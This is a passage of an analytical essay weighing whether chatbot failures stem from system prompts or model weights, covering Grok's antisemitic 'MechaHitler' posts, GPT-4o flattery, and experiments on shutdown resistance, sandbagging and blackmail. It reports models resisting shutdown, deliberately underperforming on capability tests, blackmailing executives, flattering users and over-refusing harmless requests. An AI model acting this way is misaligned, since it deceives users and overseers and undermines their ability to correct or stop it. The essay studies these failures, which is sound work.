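Early coverage focused on the published prompt. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* traced the posts to the weekend's edit and noted that xAI had removed the "politically incorrect" line on the Tuesday. The three lines that xAI later blamed came instead from the old instructions, which, according to 80,000 Hours, opened by describing Grok as "maximally based" (slang for being unafraid to offend). The two texts are worded similarly enough to confuse people, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* treats them as one.

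The mix-up matters because the best-known doubts about the prompt explanation concern the published line. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *No, Grok, No*, was "very confident" that adding that line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have caused nothing similar, and he presumed that further training was involved. Messing's remark about duct tape was also about the published line. Both may have been right, and xAI's final account doesn't contradict them, because the published line is not among the three lines xAI blamed. After the outage, xAI restored a version of it that asked for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". 80,000 Hours describes later trouble with Grok that summer but no second outbreak. By then, however, xAI had also added its filter and, in its own words, "refactored the entire system", so the absence of a second outbreak doesn't prove that the line was harmless on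 8 July.

The timing partly supports xAI's explanation. The neutral reply about politics on 7 July came after the published edit and before the old instructions returned, which suggests that the old instructions made the difference. But this is only one reply, and other evidence may count against the explanation. Mowshowitz collected milder antisemitic replies in which Grok agreed that Jewish executives fill Hollywood films with subversive themes. He places them before the worst posts but gives no dates. If they came before 11 p.m. on 7 July, Grok was already producing antisemitic material without the old instructions. That would count against xAI's explanation under Mackie's test, which is whether anything else was already enough to produce the failure.

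Even then, the weights would not be the only possible cause. An X user whom Mowshowitz quotes had noticed that a larger prompt edit two days earlier removed instructions to be cautious about X posts and web results. Without them, other users' posts in a thread could have influenced the replies more.

Users could talk to Grok privately as well as on X, and Mowshowitz wrote that by all reports the private version had stayed normal. A similar comparison provides much of the support for Anthropic's account of its Claude Code faults, since customers who reached the models by another route were unaffected. But the two versions of Grok may have differed in their weights as well as their instructions. 80,000 Hours mentions "decent evidence", which xAI has not confirmed, that the company had quietly put a new reasoning model behind the public bot that weekend. Private users also asked their questions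 without a hostile thread above them or a crowd competing for the most shocking screenshot.

xAI said that it had found the three lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". That is the right method, but the statement contains no failure rates. It doesn't make clear whether each line was harmful alone or, as in the four-line example, only in combination.

"Deprecated" normally describes something that was once in use, though 80,000 Hours calls the instructions a shelved version that xAI never meant to release. If an older Grok had run on the same instructions for weeks without praising Hitler, the newer weights would have to be part of the explanation, while a failure in the older model would give more reason to blame the instructions. xAI is in a position to know which happened, but its public explanation doesn't include the instructions' history.

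### Musk blames the foundation model

On 12 July, within a day of xAI's explanation, Musk posted his own, which the technology news site Maginative (2025) reproduces. He wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a "woke" Grok and MechaHitler, the name Grok had given itself. He said he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the product of pretraining, so Musk was blaming the weights.

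Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, repeated the company's position to members of Congress. She said the posts "stemmed not from the underlying Grok language model itself" but from the faulty update, which had made the bot too prone to mirroring, Jewish Insider reported. The lawmakers had asked what xAI did to keep antisemitic content out of its training sets, and whether tests before the updates had shown warning signs. If the model had nothing to do with the posts, the question about training sets matters much less.

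Lim and Musk can both be right, because Lim was explaining why the posts began on a particular night, while Musk was explaining why he couldn't find a prompt that made Grok behave as he wanted. But if Musk is right, Lim's explanation is incomplete. If the same weights kept producing one extreme or the other through hours of prompt editing, then, as the trigger view predicts, the model was failing under many prompts and not just under one bad set of instructions.

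This is only an anecdote, because Musk published neither the prompts he tried nor the replies he got. He may not have meant Nazi material by "garbage", since he wrote the next day that the internet holds a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense and a much smaller one from the right. His post also promoted xAI's next foundation model, which he said would be much better.

Outside experts also pointed to training. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he wasn't surprised, because developers first train these models on unfiltered online text. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, noted that xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X. But he also thought the prompt mattered, and told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how such systems respond.

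Engadget pointed out that a gradual drift in the data wouldn't explain a change this sudden, though X may have supplied more hateful text as its users and moderation changed. The instructions, the weights or both must have changed that night. In June Musk had asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts on which to train Grok, and many of the replies were false. His request shows what he wanted from training, but not whether Grok had been trained on any of those replies by July.

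### How much extremist text a model reads

Nobody outside xAI can search Grok's training data, but researchers can estimate how much extremist writing a typical corpus contains. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) examined Dolma, an open corpus of about 3 trillion tokens used to train the OLMo models. They used four language models to screen 200,000 randomly chosen documents for extremist speech under three definitions, one from the British government and two from scholars. A fifth model, GPT-4o mini, rechecked the flagged documents. When the prompt combined all three definitions, between 217 and 280 documents were still classified as extremist after the recheck, depending on which model had screened them first.

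Mattheis, a specialist in extremism, then read 30 of the remaining texts. Ten contained extremist narratives, nine of them right-wing, and six more were hate speech without such a narrative. The rest included news reports about extremists and political arguments that were hard to judge out of context. Since about half of the texts contained extremist narratives or hate speech, Nikolaev and Mattheis estimated that roughly 100 of the 200,000 documents did, or one in 2,000.

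Dolma has about 5 billion non-code documents, so that rate implies about 2.5 million extremist or hateful ones, or 250,000 if the estimate is ten times too high. The expert check was small, with 16 hits out of 30. If those 30 were a simple random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 70%, but that uncertainty is much smaller than the tenfold error allowed for above. The search also could not count documents that the first models missed, which is why Nikolaev and Mattheis treat their figure as a lower bound.

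So the evidence supports the experts' premise. Most of Dolma comes from web collections that many developers use, and any similar training set will contain a great deal of Nazi rhetoric. This helps explain how Grok could write fluently in the language of the online far right even though its instructions contained none of it.

The same finding weakens training data as an explanation of why Grok failed and other chatbots did not, since nearly all large models would have been trained on this material. The difference would have to come from something less common, such as the amount of text from X, the post-training, the instructions or the threads. The estimate shows that a model could have learned the slogans, but not how readily Grok would produce them. Working that out would require knowing what xAI did after pretraining, and xAI has published little about it.

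### What Grok mirrored

xAI's account depends on mirroring, the claim that Grok took its tone and some of its opinions from the posts it was answering. If mirroring came only from the old instructions, it should be rare at other times. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GROKSET*, collected almost 1.1 million posts from 182,707 public conversations with Grok between March and early October 2025. They ran a program called Detoxify over Grok's replies to detect toxic language, and three annotators read all 366 that it flagged.

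Those 366 made up 0.09% of Grok's replies. Grok rarely used toxic language unprompted. In some cases a user had asked it to play a character. One, for example, wanted a condolence message about floods in Nepal translated with swear words in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg. In others the user had been hostile or profane, and Grok answered the same way. One person swore at Grok and used a slur while asking why a dead animal's feet were moving in boiling water, and Grok gave an accurate but obscenity-filled explanation of muscle proteins.

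The conversations cover seven months, but the old instructions were active for only 16 hours, which suggests that Grok had some tendency to match a user's tone at other times too. That fits the view that deployment settings trigger existing tendencies, with the old instructions strengthening a habit Grok already had. It doesn't prove that the habit was in the weights, because xAI's ordinary prompts during those months may also have encouraged it.

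The habit of matching a rude user's vocabulary also looks too mild to support xAI's explanation, which has to account for Grok recommending Hitler to someone who hadn't mentioned him. Detoxify flagged no threats and no attacks on ethnic or religious groups. Nearly everything it found was swearing, insults or sexual language.

But the data provide almost no information about 8 July itself. Migliarini and colleagues sampled July at about half the usual rate, roughly 150 conversations for every six hours, or about 400 for the whole outage. They warn that X may have deleted the worst posts before they could collect them, and NPR confirms that many of the July posts disappeared. Hundreds of people saw Grok attack Jews that day, so the count of zero attacks on groups mostly reflects posts missing from the collection or attacks the program failed to detect.

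Because the annotators also started from the toxic replies, finding that many followed hostile messages doesn't show how often a hostile message led to a toxic reply. If Grok stayed polite to 999 of 1,000 abusive users, the annotators would still find mirroring in the one remaining case. Measuring the tendency would require starting with the hostile messages and counting the replies of each kind, preferably for several chatbots.

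Screenshots of the July posts have a similar weakness. Mowshowitz cautions that messages to Grok could contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show everything the model had read. Some of the content certainly came from users. 80,000 Hours traces the name "MechaHitler", originally a video game character, to a user's remark in a thread that no longer exists. But in the exchange about the twentieth-century figure, the visible question doesn't name anyone, so Grok supplied Hitler's name itself unless the name was in the hidden context.

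### A meme that came back through web search

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the outage. Within a week users found that if they asked for its surname, it might answer "Hitler". Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the web, and there it found the viral story of Grok calling itself MechaHitler.

The content fairly clearly came from the search results, which included the name, and xAI didn't blame the old instructions this time. The earlier failure had become input for the later one through those results, which xAI doesn't write and can't fully control.

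The model still contributed to the failure. Asked a harmless question about itself, Grok 4 searched the internet and accepted a joke as fact, where another model might have replied that it has no surname. xAI responded by editing the prompt again to say that outside sources "cannot be trusted" on questions about Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences, and that Grok should avoid searching in these cases. The company later added "even when asked" to the instruction, which suggests that the first version was incomplete.

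On the subject it covers, a prompt of this kind hides Grok 4's tendency to treat search results as reliable, but the tendency remains on every other subject. Tests under different prompts can measure whether Grok 4's replies depend on its instructions as heavily as these repairs imply.

### When the setting supplied the topic or the aim

In July nobody had told Grok to praise Hitler. In some other incidents, the unwanted behaviour was close to what someone had asked for.

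In February 2025, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on the platform and had it display its reasoning. The displayed reasoning included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then a senior xAI engineer, confirmed that an employee had added the instruction and said the company had removed it. The instruction explains both the timing and the content of the failure, and because Babuschkin confirmed it, the evidence doesn't depend on Grok's output alone.

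In May, Grok began to answer questions about baseball, animals and taxes by discussing "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said on 15 May that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. An instruction that applies to every conversation would explain why South Africa came up in a conversation about a pitcher's salary. A tendency in the weights might make a model say something false about South Africa when asked, but it wouldn't make the model raise the subject in unrelated conversations.

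In the baseball conversation, Grok called the claim "highly debated" and added that South African courts had described it as "imagined". This wording suggests that the instruction led Grok to raise the topic, while the model's usual habit of presenting both sides shaped what it said about it. The text of the modification would show how much of that balance xAI's unknown editor had asked for.

Around the same time, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of 6 million Jewish deaths in the Holocaust. The members of Congress noted that xAI had blamed this on an unauthorised modification too. An instruction to discuss South Africa would not by itself make Grok doubt the Holocaust death toll, so the explanation is much weaker for this reply unless the modification covered more than xAI disclosed. The company promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees changing them without review.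 By xAI's own account, a software update two months later gave Grok instructions that were not in the published prompts.

An older failure, in Google's Gemini app, followed from something Google was trying to do. In February 2024, Google switched off the app's ability to generate images of people, three weeks after introducing it, because some pictures of people in historical settings were plainly wrong. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the company had "tuned" the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests.

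"Tuned" could mean further training of the weights, changes to the instructions around them, or both. According to reports at the time, the app rewrote users' requests, inserting words about ethnicity or gender before passing them to Imagen 2, the underlying image model. Raghavan's post doesn't mention rewriting. If the reports were accurate, the fault lay in the app's configuration, and Imagen 2 was following the prompts it received. The fault would have been in the weights if Google had adjusted the image model itself.

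Raghavan's wording is consistent with either reading. He described the app as separate from "our underlying AI models", but attributed the excessive refusals to "the model" becoming too cautious. Switching off the feature stopped both problems, but it would have done so whatever their cause.

The post does show that people at Google chose to make the system vary people's appearance, so the excessive variation can be explained without a hidden tendency. Grok's failure in July was different because the three lines blamed for it specified a manner of speaking, but the result included a political programme.

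### GPT-4o's flattery, step by step

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is informative because OpenAI changed the weights and the prompt at different times. It began rolling out new weights on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT began to flatter users, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong.

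The timing of GPT-4o's flattery suggests that training caused it. OpenAI had combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresh data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. In an early assessment, the company said it believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It said the added signal from users' ratings probably increased the flattery, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The cause may therefore be a combination of training changes that nobody had tested for this effect, rather than any single change.

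The prompt edit on Sunday night changed only the configuration. OpenAI says the edit quickly removed much of the harm, but gives no figures. The flattery must therefore have depended partly on the prompt, even though training had caused it. If OpenAI had stopped there, an outsider could easily have concluded that the prompt was at fault.

The rollback that began on Monday restored the earlier weights, and the answers became more balanced. By then, users had seen the old weights with the old prompt, the new weights with the old prompt, and the new weights with a corrective prompt. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the corrective prompt stayed in place after the rollback, so users may not have seen it with the old weights. OpenAI also didn't publish how often the failure occurred under any combination. Still, the order of events supports OpenAI's diagnosis better than a single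 reversal could.

Deployment settings may have played a smaller part from the start. OpenAI had seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made GPT-4o's flattery worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The same weights could therefore produce more flattery for a long-standing user than for a new one.

Before the release, a few expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI's routine evaluations and a small user trial looked good. None of the company's pre-deployment checks tested for flattery. The user trial was badly suited to catching flattery because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward signal had trained the model to get that same kind of approval. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that decision wrong.

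### Timing, reversal and the companies' interests

A company's logs are good evidence of when a change went live, and of whether the failure started soon afterwards and ended when engineers undid the change. Outsiders can partly confirm the timing, as they did when Polish users noticed the change in Grok within hours. People would probably have noticed the same failure earlier if it had been common for weeks before.

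Grok's better behaviour after xAI removed the old instructions is weaker evidence about the cause. As with the prompt edit to GPT-4o, it can't show that the model's weights played no part. xAI also added a filter and, by its own account, reworked the entire system at the same time, and some of the users who had been baiting Grok may have moved on by the time it returned.

In its public account, xAI doesn't describe giving the same instructions and threads to other models, and outsiders can't repeat the episode exactly without the deleted threads. The misconfigured cyber tests of 2026 are valuable here because several models were run in the same faulty setup.

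Companies also have a stake in whether a failure is attributed to deployment settings or to the model. An engineer can delete a bad instruction overnight, while a fault in the weights may affect every product built on them. xAI was launching Grok 4 in the same week, and a week after the outage the US military announced contracts with four AI companies, including xAI. Google took care to distinguish the Gemini app from its search engine and its underlying models. These interests are a reason to ask for the measurements behind the companies' explanations, though they don't make the explanations false.

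OpenAI's account deserves somewhat more trust on this point, because the company blamed its own training and admitted that managers had gone ahead despite testers' doubts. OpenAI still had some self-interest in giving that account, since explaining a mistake quickly can win back customers and the company could restore the old weights. Musk's two explanations are harder to use because he blamed the prompt in the days around Grok 4's launch and the foundation model when he was promising a better one.

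## Experiments that change the instructions and keep the model

Outside researchers run experiments like xAI's ablations on models they can access, and unlike xAI, they publish failure rates. They keep the weights fixed, change an instruction, run the model many times under each version, and compare how often the behaviour appears. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, the change in instruction caused the difference for that model, that input and the rest of that prompt.

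Because sampling is random, experimenters need many runs to detect a modest effect. If a rewording lowers a failure rate from 15% to 10%, the drop is about one standard error with 100 runs per wording, and differences of that size often occur by chance. With 1,000 runs per wording, the same drop is more than three standard errors and would rarely be due to chance alone.

Almost any edit to the instructions alters a model's answers in some way, so the direction of the change matters too. Kim and colleagues recorded how often a judgment changed between prompts and whether it moved towards the answer the prompt stressed. Researchers testing commercial models also have to assume that the developer's hidden instructions stayed the same.

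### The "politically incorrect" line as a neutral baseline

*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) describes a way for outsiders to detect when a company has quietly steered its chatbot's opinions. Kröger and Barkett asked a model the same five open-ended questions repeatedly under two system prompts. A program turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged the lists for each prompt, and measured how similar the two averages were. It then randomly shuffled the answers to each question between the two prompts many times, recalculating the similarity each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles gave a similarity as low as the original, the program reported that the prompts differed.

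The experiments used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4 with two sets of changed prompts. The first set gave the model a religious outlook. The second gave it a belief in a conspiracy theory and asked it to let its beliefs guide its answers without mentioning them, and the questions were about politics in general. Across both sets, the program detected 407 of 417 changed prompts and raised 5 false alarms on 183 unchanged ones.

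For a more realistic test, Kröger and Barkett took xAI's published system prompt for Grok 4 and wrote a second version with a conservative Christian slant. The program classified all 50 comparisons correctly, 37 with the slanted version and 13 with no change. They called xAI's prompt the neutral one, although it contained the "politically incorrect" sentence that early coverage had blamed for the July posts. Their slanted version kept that sentence and added that such claims should also fit a conservative Christian worldview. They never compared Grok 4 with and without the sentence, so their result can't show its effect.

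In this experiment, "neutral" meant whatever xAI had deployed, because that was the baseline. The program looked for changes from that baseline, so it would have raised no alarm if xAI's standard prompt already tilted Grok 4's answers.

After the July outage, xAI was using the sentence in an ordinary product prompt, which two researchers took as an unremarkable baseline. Their choice is also weak evidence that the sentence is not enough to produce Nazi rhetoric by itself. But they asked polite questions about subjects such as school curricula and pandemic rules, without a hostile thread, and measured how far the answers moved rather than whether they were harmful. The prompt also told Grok 4 to reject any vulgar posts it had written earlier. A direct test would run the prompt on hostile threads with and without that one sentence, and count the antisemitic replies in each case.

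Kröger and Barkett acknowledge that the method is so sensitive that even typing errors in a system prompt can trigger it. They also give an example of a meaningful shift, using two answers about abortion. With a plain prompt, the model listed points of agreement and disagreement. With a prompt that cast it as a respected member of a conservative Christian community, it argued for protecting "unborn children" and never mentioned religion. The instruction supplied the slant here, so explaining it doesn't require a hidden conservative tendency in the weights.

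### The same information in a different place

An operator can also change a model's behaviour by moving information between the system prompt and the user's message. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models from 2024 which of 50 demographic groups the user belonged to, using one placement or the other. They asked for 200 words about each of the 50 groups, and a separate program scored how negative each description was. For each group described, they calculated the range between the highest and lowest negative scores across the 50 user groups. A large average range means that how negatively the model described a group depended heavily on which group the user belonged to.

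The range was usually larger when the system prompt named the audience than when the user's message did. The difference was 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.227 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.127 for GPT-4o, 0.062 for Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B and −0.003 for GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo" when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described them as people who draw on ideas from both sides when the user's message gave the same information.

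The models also ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios. Neumann and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. When there are no ties, tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Four cases make six pairs, so swapping two neighbours gives (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rankings differed by one such swap in an organ transplant scenario. It ranked the cases A, B, C, D when the statement that the user was Black appeared in the user's message, and A, C, B, D when it appeared in the system prompt. With the system prompt version, it also switched into an imitation of Black American dialect.

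In all six models except Claude 3.5 Haiku, naming the group in the system prompt moved the rankings further from those the model gave with no demographic information than naming it in the user's message did. When the researchers only hinted at the group through the user's tastes and habits, the user's message had more effect than the system prompt in the larger models.

These results are weaker evidence about position than the title suggests, because the two versions also differed in wording. The user's message said only "I am" followed by the group. The system prompt said who the user was and then told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity." A model that describes centrists from a socialist's viewpoint may be following that instruction. To isolate position, the experimenters would have to put identical text in both places. They also used settings meant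 to make each model give the same answer every time, so their averages cover many combinations of groups, not repeated runs of one prompt.

Still, two users with the same background could get different answers from the same weights because of text that neither can see. The difference also varied by model, from none in GPT-4o mini to a large gap in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the setting and the weights interacted.

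### The dispute over shutdown resistance

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some models interfered with their own shutdown. Each model had to solve a series of simple maths problems, using a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, it received a warning that its next request would shut the machine down. Palisade counted a run as resistance if the model got round the shutdown and went on to later problems.

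*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the rates from a later Palisade paper by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which covers thirteen models. Three of them, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Thorstad, a philosopher, doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

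Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), two members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, thought the instructions were the problem. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they built an environment similar to Palisade's and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times per wording. They used a stricter measure than Palisade did, counting anything other than immediately requesting the next problem as non-compliance, even if the model only tried to hand in its answers early. Gemini complied 7% of the time with no advance instruction, and 84% of the time when the user's message warned it about the shutdown and told it to comply.

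In the remaining 16%, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that it had to finish its main task or at least save its progress. So Rajamanoharan and Nanda rewrote the user's message again to state that the shutdown instruction took precedence over all others, and that the way to comply was to keep requesting problems. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and in another 1,000 where the message added that the model itself would be wiped and replaced. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs of each version.

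Palisade also tried clearer wordings, with mixed results. The table includes both groups' rates, but the figures for "resisted", Palisade's measure, aren't directly comparable with those for "did not comply at once", which is stricter.

| What the user's message said about shutdown | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | o3, GPT-5, Grok 4 | Resisted in 88–95% of runs |
| Nothing | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Did not comply at once in 93% |
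| Allow it | GPT-5 | Resisted in 0% |
| Allow it | o3 | Resisted in 2% |
| Allow it | Grok 4 | Resisted in 72% |
| Allow it | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Did not comply at once in 16% |
| Allow it even if it interferes with the task | Grok 4 | Resisted in 67% |
| It takes priority over "literally any other instruction" | Grok 4 | Resisted in 2% |
| It takes precedence, and here is how to comply | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini | Did not comply at once in 0% |

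The table shows how much the wording matters, but also that Grok 4 was much harder to correct than the other models. Rajamanoharan and Nanda didn't run Grok 4, so their most successful wording was never tested on it. When they tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment, those prompts worked less well than the ones they had written. Google DeepMind's post nevertheless describes the two sets of observations as largely consistent.

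A small independent replication supports both groups' measurements. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week project from an AI safety training organisation, used Palisade's code and OpenAI's o4-mini. When the system prompt included an instruction to allow the shutdown, the model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's trial. BlueDot attributes the gap to the small sample, but the gap is about two standard errors, which is near the limit of what chance would normally produce. The model never resisted in another 100 runs that used wording modelled on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's.

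BlueDot notes that in Palisade's trials, the instruction to allow shutdown was less effective in the system prompt than in the user's message. Developers generally intend the system prompt to have more authority, so an operator who relied on that would have put the instruction where it worked less well.

### Whether the instruction was at fault

Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that ambiguous instructions caused the resistance, and that this environment offers little evidence of a drive for self-preservation. A control experiment is good evidence for the second conclusion. When they sent the shutdown order only after the models had submitted their answers, all three models complied every time. A model with a survival drive would have had as much reason to resist then as earlier. Palisade's researchers hadn't claimed a survival drive, and they also thought the models were largely trying to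 finish the task.

Ambiguous instructions are a less plausible explanation for the resistance. The system prompt in BlueDot's replication told o4-mini to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task," which gave the shutdown priority, yet the model still resisted in about one run in seven. Grok 4 resisted in two-thirds of runs after a similar clarification. If a stronger instruction was needed, then the models understood what the user wanted, but their weights made them favour finishing the task strongly enough to override a plain request.

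Another possibility is that the models didn't believe the warning. In the discussion below the DeepMind post, one of its authors compares the setup to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. A player might reasonably treat the announcement as part of the puzzle. A language model that classified Gemini's reasoning found this interpretation in 33% of non-compliant runs without an advance instruction, and in 89% of the much smaller number with one. If this interpretation drove the behaviour, the same model might well accept a real shutdown. But the classifier was Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, people checked only a sample of its results, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what caused its actions.

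One commenter objected that the rewording had only outweighed the model's reasons for avoiding shutdown. On this reading, the model could still work out that staying on would help it finish the task, but it gave more weight to an explicit order. The new sentence therefore only hides the tendency, which will reappear wherever the instructions lack such a sentence. The author replied that a goal that comes from the user's request and can be overridden by a sentence about priorities is much less dangerous than one the model carries from task to task. He also said the case was no longer much evidence for a goal that persists across tasks.

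The two sides disagree more about how far instructions can be trusted than about the experiment. Both accept that the model continued its task after a stop signal and that an explicit order prevented this. A successful rewording therefore shows that the original instruction was a cause and that changing it fixes the problem in this setup. It also shows that any competing tendency was weak enough for one sentence to override. Gemini had no failures in 1,000 runs, so its remaining failure rate is probably below about 0.3%. These results don't show whether the model misunderstood the original instruction or has a tendency that the better instruction suppresses.

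Thorstad is more sceptical of the original finding. He points out that the study used a single task in which resistance did no significant harm, and that most of the resistance after clarification came from one of the thirteen models, Grok 4. He suggests that the results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance. This is a fair answer to the claim that all advanced models resist shutdown, but those results aren't relevant to an operator deciding whether to use Grok 4.

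### When a rewording changes too much

In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya (2026) generalise from the shutdown case, writing that if clarifying the task's priorities removes a behaviour, ambiguity was probably the cause. Rajamanoharan and Nanda advised their project, so this isn't an independent endorsement.

Gerson and Aditya applied the rule to sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. A model took an arithmetic test that would decide whether developers deployed it. One file said that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would instead be trained further to remove knowledge. DeepSeek R1 could score near 100%, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. In its reasoning, it often quoted a sentence saying that the testers wanted to find out whether they could deploy it, and concluded that the testers wanted a low score.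 After Gerson and Aditya removed that sentence and edited the file, the rate fell to 4.2%, close to what ordinary errors would produce. For o3, the rate fell from 31.6% to zero.

The researchers concluded that confusion about the user's wishes entirely explained the sandbagging. But their edits also made the file longer and moved the passage about consequences into a list of past changes at the bottom, with a note that the section had been removed so that models wouldn't see it, although the policy still applied. A model that cared about being deployed might have overlooked the threat or given it less importance. Removing only the confusing sentence would have distinguished between confusion and the threat as explanations.

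In their companion post, *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson call careful changes to the prompt their most effective way of checking a hypothesis, but ask how an experimenter can know what a change really altered. When a reader disputed the o3 result in the post's discussion, Aditya and Gerson said they were less confident about o3 because they couldn't read its full reasoning, and regretted how strongly they had put the conclusion.

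The same post describes a case where no single edit nearly eliminated the behavior. A model had to improve an email to investors, and found a company document showing that the main client used the product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, disclosed this in the email in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical content of the document lowered the rate to 35%, and each of several other edits lowered it by about 10 points or less. When Aditya and Gerson combined the edits, the rate fell to about 3%. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made a difference only after they had removed several other motives.

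An experimenter who tested only the country in the original prompt would have concluded that it was irrelevant. One who deleted only the ethical passage could have explained nearly half the disclosures, but not the rest. DeepSeek V3.2 never disclosed the client in the same situation. Kimi's results therefore show which parts of the prompt affected Kimi, but not why Kimi reacted to them when DeepSeek didn't.

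### Paraphrase and transfer

Paraphrasing helps experimenters tell whether a failure came from a faulty instruction or from a tendency in the model that the fix merely hides, provided that they reword both the instruction that failed and the one that fixed it. If ordinary requests to stop keep failing and only an emphatic one works, the model has a tendency that operators will keep encountering.

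By this check, the shutdown results differ between models. GPT-5 and o3 almost always complied with a simple request in the user's message, so much of the problem came from leaving that request out. Grok 4 ignored two reasonable wordings in most runs but complied with the strongest. Testing several more paraphrases of each wording, with the same meaning and emphasis, would make this contrast more reliable.

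Experimenters also have to vary the wording of their questions. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, measured the political leanings of two widely used models on six subjects, including immigration and the war in Ukraine. He wrote some questions by inserting a topic into a fixed template and had a language model write others in the style of real users. The two kinds of question produced systematically different estimates for the same model, topic and user's viewpoint. The difference was clearest with questions meant to be neutral, where the templates exaggerated a leaning that their own wording had suggested. A researcher who used only one set of questions might have attributed that leaning to the model's weights.

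A model may also recognise from artificial wording that it is being tested. When people and language models ranked questions by how likely a real user was to type them, the models separated the templates from the rest much more sharply than the people did. Chalkidis did not test whether recognising an artificial question changes a model's answer. If it does, an experimenter's careful rewording could change the model's behaviour by making the situation look more or less like a test.

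Another check is to keep the corrected instruction and change the situation, to see whether the fix transfers. Rajamanoharan and Nanda say that resistance could return in a modified version of their environment, and BlueDot suggests raising the stakes or making the shutdown look like a system fault. Replacing the specific instruction with a general one would also help. A commenter predicted that telling the model its real goal was to obey the user's intent would not stop the resistance. One of the authors agreed, saying the model wouldn't know what the user intended in such a strange situation. Both were guessing, not reporting a result. If they are right, the fix depends on someone foreseeing the particular failure.

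An Anthropic experiment removes the conflict between instructions in a different way. A model working in a fictional company learned from emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, the model had no assigned goal, and the emails said its replacement had the same priorities. According to the passage a commenter quotes under the DeepMind post, most models still resorted to blackmail. They had no unfinished task to weigh against a shutdown order, so the ambiguity Rajamanoharan and Nanda identified can't explain this result.

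The result doesn't establish a survival drive either. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, poor reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the setup, and the emails gave the model an obvious way to commit blackmail. But the result does show why fixing a model's behavior in one situation doesn't prove that it will behave well in others. An informative next experiment would add a plain instruction to accept replacement, reword it several ways, and test it in settings with and without an opportunity for blackmail. Investigators of the 2026 cyber tests did part of this when they reran models with altered information. If one ordinary sentence worked in every setting, the missing instruction would be the better explanation, whereas if each new setting needed its own sentence, operators would be suppressing an existing tendency case by case.

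## Experiments that change the model and keep the instructions

Changing the model while keeping the instructions fixed directly tests whether deployment settings trigger tendencies already in the model. Kimi K2.5 disclosed the Myanmar client in most runs and DeepSeek V3.2 never did, though both models read the same documents.

How much such a comparison proves depends on what else the experimenter controls. Researchers who run open-weight models on their own machines know every instruction the model reads. Closed models run on the developer's servers, and researchers reach them through a programming interface (API). The developer may add instructions, filters or sampling defaults without disclosing them, so a difference between two closed models must come from the weights or from hidden vendor settings. Consumer apps also add features such as a long system prompt, memory and web search.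 API results therefore apply best to firms that build on the model, and may be wrong for people using the app. A tester who used only the API in spring 2026 would have missed all three faults in Claude Code.

### Sixteen models and a chance to blackmail

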